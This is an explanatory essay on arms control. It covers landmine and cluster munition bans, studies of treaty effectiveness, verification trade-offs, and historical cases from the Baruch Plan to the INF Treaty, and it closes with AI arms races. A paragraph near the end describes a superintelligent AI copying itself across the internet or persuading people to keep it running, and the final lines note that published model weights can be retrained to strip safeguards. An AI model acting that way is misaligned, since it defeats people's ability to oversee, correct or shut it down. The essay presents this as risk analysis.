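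The Mine Ban Treaty greatly reduced its members' stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and that 157 of the 162 current members say they have none. The treaty may also have influenced the United States, which is not a member. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the United States stopped producing antipersonnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025, however, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets commanders use the mines anywhere.

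By then the treaty was losing members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, the dates the mine-clearance charity MAG had given. All five cited the threat from Russia. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

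Ukraine could not follow them because the treaty doesn't allow a country to withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025, Ukraine instead announced that it would "suspend" the treaty, which the other members rejected as unlawful. Ukraine has since produced and used antipersonnel mines, including some that it drops from drones.

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. This figure does not measure how well members of the Mine Ban Treaty kept their promises, because the two countries with the most casualties, Myanmar and Syria, had never joined, and many victims step on explosives left over from earlier fighting.

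The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, has a similar record. Ninety-four states signed it in 2008, and The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* reports that it now has 112 members. Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* reports that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, and that the United States, Russia, China and India have not joined.

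No member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions is confirmed to have used the weapons since states adopted the treaty in May 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). But many of the states most likely to want them never joined. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, used them in the year to mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, most of them in Ukraine. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

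### What happens when researchers count

A handful of famous cases can support almost any conclusion, so researchers have looked for patterns across many treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest such study. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Eighty-two of those, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to pool their results.

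The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic:

*Z* = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

The standard error measures the estimate's uncertainty, and a score above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to come from chance alone. If one treaty appears to cut a harm by 40 per cent with a standard error of 20 points, and another by 2 per cent with a standard error of 1 point, both score 2. The pooled scores therefore show how reliably researchers can detect an effect more than how large it is.

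Only treaties on trade and finance had consistent effects in the intended direction. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties were associated with harm, and the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Agreements negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better. Effects were larger when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification, so Poirier and Hoffman suspect that the negotiations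 may matter more than the resulting law.

These findings should lower confidence that a signed treaty will change behaviour, but they don't establish that arms control fails. The study considered only treaties between more than two countries, which excludes the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The failure to detect an effect may also reflect weak data, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties lack sufficiently rigorous research. The pooled results cover 53 treaties. *Lessons for COP30* describes the work as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist. The result on enforcement is a correlation, which may arise because governments accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

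Scharre and Lamberth's survey is more encouraging. It covers 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban. They graded the outcomes themselves, but could not tell what had happened in three of the oldest cases. Of the other 41, they judged 26 successful or mostly successful. Six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War and three had mixed results. The failures include the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow and rules meant to protect civilians from submarines and bombers.

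The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful if states restrained themselves while it applied, whereas Hoffman and colleagues pooled estimates of the difference treaties made. Scharre and Lamberth therefore count the ban on weapons on the moon as a success, although it is not clear that anyone would have put weapons there. They also give that ban the same weight as limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, so 26 out of 41 is not the probability that the next agreement will work. They finished grading in 2022, before any state had left the landmine treaty.

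### Two biases in the record

States often sign treaties that only require what they would have done anyway. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no use for landmines and the other 20 face a hostile neighbour. If the 80 sign a ban and the 20 stay out, a researcher will find that no member lays mines and many non-members do, even if the treaty changed nobody's plans.

*State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, an analysis of which states ratify weapons bans, argues that an insecure environment delays or prevents ratification. Governments also shape the terms of these bans to suit themselves. Australia, for example, wanted to keep an artillery shell that releases two small anti-tank weapons, so it made sure that the definition of a cluster munition would not cover the shell.

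Five of Russia's neighbours seem to have accepted the landmine ban while they thought they could do without mines, but the treaty still slowed them when they changed their minds. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) records that Lithuania ratified the ban in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined over the next two years, and Finland and Poland did so in 2012 or soon after. All five reconsidered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They had to give six months' notice to leave, and Finland does not expect to start producing mines until 2028.

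The same bias can make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic credit, knowing they will suffer little for breaking them. If so, membership would correlate with abuse even where the treaty did no harm.

The other bias is that restraint that succeeds early leaves little trace. Nobody can count the blinding lasers that armies decided not to buy. When every country joins a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Some restraint involves no treaty. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. In the late 1970s, after a public outcry, the United States halted its plan to deploy neutron bombs in Europe. These bombs would have killed people while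 leaving most buildings standing. The United States and the Soviet Union both demonstrated anti-satellite weapons and then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s.

Historians know about these cases because the weapons had become public. If officials quietly rejected an idea at the planning stage, the only evidence may be a memo in a closed archive, so the record of restraint is probably better than a list of treaties suggests. But such lists also leave out many failures. Scharre and Lamberth stress that states usually compete over military technology without any limits, and their table omits the machine gun and radar because it covers only technologies that someone tried to control.

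The best evidence that agreements can work comes from states that gave up something they had, or held back despite a strong reason not to. The destruction of the American and Russian chemical arsenals meets that standard, as does the restraint in using gas in the Second World War. But generals had already found gas disappointing, and none of these cases involved rival great powers all giving up a weapon they expected to decide a war.

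### Cases and outcomes

| Agreement | What it restrained | Main powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | Use of gas projectiles | European powers joined | Failed by 1915 |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of gas and germ weapons | Most joined; US ratified in 1975 | Largely held between armed rivals in the Second World War; later violations |
| Washington and London naval treaties, 1922–36 | Number and size of warships | Five leading naval powers joined | Held for 14 years, until Japan left |
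| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons | All five recognised nuclear states joined by 1992 | Nine nuclear states, against 25 to 30 feared |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | All joined | About 98 per cent phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, possession and use | All joined | 72,304 tonnes destroyed; Syria used gas after joining |
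| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Use of lasers designed to blind permanently | US, Russia and China joined | No army has fielded one |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Production, possession and use | US, Russia and China stayed out | Over 55 million mines destroyed; five members left in 2025–26 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Production, possession and use | US, Russia and China stayed out | No confirmed use by members; one left in 2025; outsiders still use them |

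## Why do some agreements hold while others fail?

Some agreements hold because they require very little. States choose what a treaty says as well as whether to join it, so high compliance may only mean that they avoid promises they would want to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) compares these states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it switches to easier music.

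Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, the first superpower limits on nuclear missiles were shallow. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Even the Montreal Protocol looked shallow in 1996, because most of the cuts in CFCs up to then had come before states ratified it.

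Deeper agreements need stronger punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from keeping the deal. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can protect a deal that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Real trade rules developed in a similar way in the 1990s, when governments agreed to lower trade barriers further and also took away each country's power to veto a ruling against itself.

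Arms control has no equivalent of a trade court, so usually the only punishment for building a forbidden weapon is that the other side builds it too. This helps only if the other side discovers the violation in time.

### What inspectors might see

Inspectors can check whether each side is keeping an arms control agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often can't agree on inspections because an inspector who can catch cheating may also learn what an enemy needs in order to attack.

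In their model, state B could arm in secret, and state A could respond with an arms race or a war that would be costly for both. They can instead make a deal in which B does not arm and A gives it better terms in whatever dispute they have. Cheating must not pay, or B will break the deal. Let λ be the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be what the two states save by avoiding the race, *G* what B gains if it gets the weapon before it is caught, and *k* the cost of a round of work. Leaving out the small discount for a one-round delay, A can offer B enough to keep it honest if

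[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, since A withdraws the reward if it catches B at work or sees the finished weapon. The right side is what B can expect to gain. If λ is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, A has to detect at least 62.5 per cent of unfinished attempts. If a more powerful weapon raises *G* to 50, the minimum rises to 87.5 per cent.

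Inspection must also be safe for B. The more A's inspectors see of B's bases and weaknesses, the better A would do in a war, and at some point A would rather attack than keep the deal. If A reaches that point once inspections are thorough enough to catch 70 per cent of attempts to cheat, the two states can make a deal over the weaker weapon but not over the stronger one, which needs more thorough inspection, even though both would save the cost of a race.

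Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned whether B was cheating but nothing else of military use, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. A would see any cheating at once, and the two states would be in the same race they would have had without a deal. This seems too optimistic about breakout, because it assumes that A could respond as fast after years of restraint as it could have at the start. A state that has closed its factories and lost its engineers would be slower.

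Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To verify the suspension, inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if inspectors could have verified Iraq's disarmament without endangering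 the regime. That is hard to know, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

The trade-off also helps explain why the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships while talks on armies and aircraft failed. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on armies and aircraft, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But in 1933 the British government feared that inspections would reveal its military weakness, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

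Ships were easier to count than to weigh. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced and that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The United States apparently missed most of Japan's violations. The British navy had expected small excesses to go unnoticed and thought they would matter little.

### Which technologies states can inspect

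How severe this trade-off is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They classified each case by how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

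| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Possible if inspections are limited: warships, aircraft, artillery, shorter-range missiles |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

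States sometimes accept intrusive inspections of their nuclear plants because inspectors learn little there about the country's other military capabilities, such as its tanks or aircraft. Inspectors have to go inside because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal their nuclear know-how, but mentioned no wider military risk.

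Technologies can move from one part of the table to another. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors at both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement that followed to better spy satellites rather than to this difference between missiles and rockets. The satellites improved at about the same time as the missiles changed, so their effects are hard to separate.

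Space technology became harder to control. By the time the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not prove it was harmless. Two more attempts in the 1980s also failed.

Vaynman and Volpe already knew which talks had succeeded when they classified the technologies, and only five of their cases fall in the group with the worst prospects. Their table is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating the odds of success. They expect AI to join the worst group, and suggest that states may do better to agree to ban certain uses of AI than to restrict who may have it.

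### Haggling over the terms

Rivals who can safely check on each other still have to agree on terms. The prisoner's dilemma leaves this step out because it offers only one way to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there are nearly always many possible treaties that both sides would prefer to none, and that each wants the version that favours it.

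Fearon models the bargaining as a contest in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Suppose that an agreement would be worth 1 a year in total. One version gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, and the other reverses the shares. Until they agree, each side loses 0.2 a year. If neither gives in at once, the average delay in years is

*T* = *d* / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*]),

where *d* is the difference between the two versions (here 0.4), *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly losses, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, they take four years on average to agree. At 5 per cent they take eight years, and at 2 per cent they take twenty. Patient states are better at keeping agreements, but they also have more reason to hold out for a good one, because they will live with the terms for a long time.

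Fearon thinks this explains why the superpowers did so little to limit their arms race in the 1950s, although both expected to face each other for decades. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Dulles knew the race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

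Coe and Vaynman put more weight on the problem of inspection, and the Soviet Union did refuse to admit inspectors. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American envoy that inspectors would no more resist spying than a mouse would resist cheese. But Fearon cites evidence that most American officials thought a build-up would make their country safer in any case. After satellites made it possible to check limits on missiles, the two sides still argued at length about which missiles to count and how many each could have. After years of disagreement over inspections for a complete test ban, the superpowers avoided the problem in 1963 with a partial ban, which covered only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

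Fearon concedes that he can test his theory only with rough comparisons, because nobody can measure a government's patience directly. If he is right, a permanent limit on a new technology will take especially long to negotiate. A temporary limit should take less time, but states have less to lose by cheating when it is about to expire.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme, after advisers told him that such weapons were unreliable and that a nuclear power didn't need them. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. Members promised to destroy any germ or toxin weapons they had and never to develop, produce or stockpile them again. They could keep germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention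 gave nobody the right to inspect. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. Its institutes secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, in a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin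 acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its cheating for 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. The threat of punishment is weaker when cheating can stay hidden for that long, and here the threat was weak anyway. The United States had given up germ weapons because it saw little use for them, so it had no strong reason to build them again in response.

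Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it was complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too. The convention required little of the United States because it had already stopped its own programme. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a great deal to comply, and it cheated.

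Inspections might not have deterred cheating, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats, and would expose companies' secrets and research on defence against germ weapons.

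However, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections, even though the chemical industry is as widespread as biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe count chemical weapons as having few uses because only specialised military units handled them, but they describe germ weapons the same way. Their two variables therefore don't fully explain why only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors.

### The INF Treaty

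In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States and its allies planned to station new American missiles there in response, while offering to negotiate. The talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) broke down in 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

Inspection was a major obstacle. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the new ones could move at night. The United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviet Union refused because inspectors could also study missiles that the treaty would not ban. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factories where American companies made other secret weapons.

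When talks resumed in 1985, both governments began to think inspection could be safer. The Americans designed a narrower inspection system. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev, by then in power, wanted better relations with the West.

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. Each side listed its missiles and where it kept them, and inspectors from the other side checked the lists. The inspectors then watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and could return at short notice to look for others. By the June 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed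 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty let both sides keep the nuclear material from the warheads.

The most difficult site was a factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived outside the gates. They could measure large containers leaving the factory and scan missiles to check that they were not SS-20s, but they could not go inside to study how the permitted missiles were made. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, which limited how much each side could learn about the other.

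American officials accepted that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a few missiles. A small hidden force would have brought little advantage, because both sides still had thousands of longer-range nuclear warheads. A complete ban also made cheating easier to recognise, since any missile of the forbidden type was a violation.

The INF Treaty was far deeper than SALT I. But Downs and colleagues doubt that it shows deep agreements can hold without enforcement, because the political system that had built the Soviet missiles soon ceased to exist. The Soviet collapse can't explain the signing, which came four years earlier, but Gorbachev's reforms may have made it possible. Because inspections and relations improved at the same time, this case alone can't show which mattered more.

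### The realist objection

Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power, think arms agreements depend more on relations between states than on inspections. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, which would make arms control possible only between states that don't need it.

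Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies this argument to Russia and China. He argues that the United States doesn't need arms treaties with Britain or France and can't get useful ones from Russia or China, because their build-ups serve their aim of replacing the American-led order. He cites the Cold War as evidence. American officials hoped that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more missiles. Instead, the Soviet Union's largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the treaty.

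The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Trachtenberg works, adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations. Between the wars, domestic politics similarly discouraged American officials from responding even to the Japanese violations they knew about. The Soviet germ weapons programme is strong evidence that a hostile state may sign a treaty it intends to break.

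In Coe and Vaynman's model, enemies can gain from limiting arms because a race costs both of them money, even if it leaves the balance of power unchanged. With good enough verification, neither has to trust the other or share its aims. But if each side expects to win the race, as Dulles did in 1955, there may be no terms that both would accept.

Rivals can also sign the same treaty for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments have often sought disarmament, stability and military advantage at once, and that the Nixon administration did so with the ABM Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance against challenges that might have drawn them into war. So a state that wants to change the world order may still want particular limits on arms.

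Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties between Washington and Moscow helped both sides reduce the danger of nuclear war, although he also credits luck. The two governments were adversaries when they signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in May 1972. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of the harbours through which the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam.

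Gray's paradox becomes untestable if its defenders take any agreement between rivals as proof that they were less hostile than they seemed. The cases fit a weaker claim better. Hostile states have accepted limits that were easy to check and required little of them, such as SALT I and the partial test ban. The INF Treaty, which required much more of both sides, came when their hostility was already easing.

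## When does an arms race become irreversible?

An arms race becomes irreversible once no later agreement could restore the choices that were open before. Rivals who can't agree on a limit today may agree later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on intermediate-range missiles, but waiting for relations to improve works only if the same choices are still open by then. A race may close only some choices, so anyone who calls it irreversible has to say which ones are gone.

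### What a race can take away

People can agree not to build a weapon, even though no agreement can make them forget how. In Clearer Thinking's *The alternate histories and possible futures of nuclear weapons* (2024), Carl Robichaud, who co-manages a fund for nuclear policy work, suggested that a world without nuclear weapons would resemble 1944. Leading physicists knew then that a bomb was possible, but building one was expensive and a government might not finish in time. Other governments would therefore have some chance to catch one that cheated before it had a bomb.

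Knowledge can also fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons designers learn much of their skill by working with each other, so a long halt could erase part of it. In the 2000s the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a secret material in one of its submarine warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. It did relearn the process, so losing skill delays a return to an arms race but doesn't rule one out.

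States can destroy weapons they have deployed, as they did with declared chemical stocks, but they can't always prove that none remain. In 1996 the US Department of Energy compared its records of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired with what it held. The two differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for several hundred bombs. Measurement errors and waste could explain the gap, but a foreign inspector could not use such records to rule out a hidden stock. That doubt matters much less under a treaty that leaves each side thousands of warheads than under one that abolishes them.

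A society can also come to depend on a technology. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Control is easy when a technology is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are clear, control is difficult. Farming is an extreme case of dependence, because the larger populations it fed could not have gone back to hunting and gathering. Dependence is easier to undo when there is a substitute. Countries could give up CFCs because manufacturers found replacements.

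A race could also leave one state so far ahead that its rivals can no longer respond. They might still resist in secret or hope for mercy, but they would have little to bargain with. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. They note doubts from James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against AI far more intelligent than people, and from other analysts, who expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

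If people lost control of AI, even the winner of the race would be harmed. Rendall and colleagues argue that a system much more intelligent than humans could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running, so the only chance to stop it would come earlier. People might still bargain with it, but they could not enforce the bargain. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

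### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, how to control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, finished their report in March. They thought inspectors alone could not police atomic plants that belonged to rival states. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Any country that ran such a plant itself would then be in violation, and nobody would have to prove what the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would gain only a small lead.

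President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before they agreed on how to inspect. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

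The two governments could not agree on who should go first because a country can't give up its knowledge of how to make a bomb. If the Americans scrapped their bombs first, the Soviet Union might build its own in secret. If the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories first, it would lose its chance to learn how to make a bomb, while the Americans would always know how.

The historian Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government was willing to take the risks the other demanded. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin ordered a full-scale programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Most historians doubt that a deal was possible, even without Baruch's additions. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the chance to put the technology under common ownership while only one state had the bomb. States could still limit the number of weapons,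 their testing and their spread, and later did.

### The hydrogen bomb

Two months after the Soviet test, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All the members present opposed it. Two of them, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting every nation to pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries' instruments would probably detect an advanced programme. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

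Truman never made the offer. His military chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and in January 1950, after advisers told him that the Russians could build it, he ordered the work to continue.

The idea returned in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, wanted to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and propose that neither side conduct one. He later called this the only kind of agreement he had thought possible with the Soviet Union, since each side would know at once if the other broke it. Officials rejected the delay because they expected Soviet work to continue and did not want to lose their lead. The United States went ahead with the test on 1 November 1952, and the explosion was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weapon of similar design three years later.

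McGeorge Bundy, who had worked with Bush on the proposal and later became national security adviser, thought the United States had missed a chance by not even asking. Herbert York, a former director of a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited at little risk. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

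Sakharov's account makes a deal in 1949 look very unlikely. The chance in 1952 is harder to judge, because Stalin died four months after the American test and a short delay would have left the decision to his successors. The test ended the chance to stop before anyone knew that the weapon worked, but it did not prevent the partial test ban of 1963.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These warheads were called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them. Flight tests were visible from a distance, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to check. But it would have had to start before either side had tested MIRVs enough to trust them.

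MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles for each one it destroys. If every missile carries ten, a single missile can destroy five.

The United States began flight-testing MIRVs, which let one missile strike several targets, in August 1968. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both countries to suspend testing and deployment. That month American negotiators offered to ban testing and deployment, but only with inspections on Soviet soil, which they had reason to expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. Its offer would have let it catch up on the technology, and the Americans saw no way to check a ban on production. Neither side looked hard for a compromise.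 The Nixon administration wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles.

The United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation to the arms talks, regarded the failure to reach a deal as a missed opportunity. A deal was more plausible than in 1946 or 1949 because the two governments were already negotiating over missiles and could watch each other's tests. But the Soviet Union would have had to stop while it was behind, and it is unclear whether its leaders would have agreed.

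### What states have undone

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs in secret. After F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, he had them dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. International inspectors checked the production records and found no sign that any bomb was missing.

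By then the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the threats that had prompted the programme were fading. Some historians also think the white government didn't want to leave the bombs to its successors. South Africa kept the enriched uranium, and nobody could remove what its scientists knew.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. SIPRI counted about 12,200 in January 2025, a fall of more than four-fifths. Some of this reduction would be slow to reverse. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations.

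But the decline has nearly stopped. About 9,600 of the warheads counted in 2025 were in military stockpiles, and that number had begun to rise slowly as China added roughly 100 a year. The last treaty limiting long-range American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026. The record on MIRVs is also mixed. By 2014 the United States had cut each of its land-based missiles to one warhead, but it kept the ability to put more back, and Russia and China still deploy land-based missiles with several.

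States have cut their nuclear arsenals, in one case to zero, but they have not undone the invention of the hydrogen bomb or the ability of the largest nuclear powers to destroy each other. The largest cuts came after political changes had removed much of the reason for the weapons, so they are weak evidence that states can reverse an arms race at the height of a rivalry.

### Published models and better methods

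An AI model is easier to copy than a bomb because it is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove many of its safeguards.

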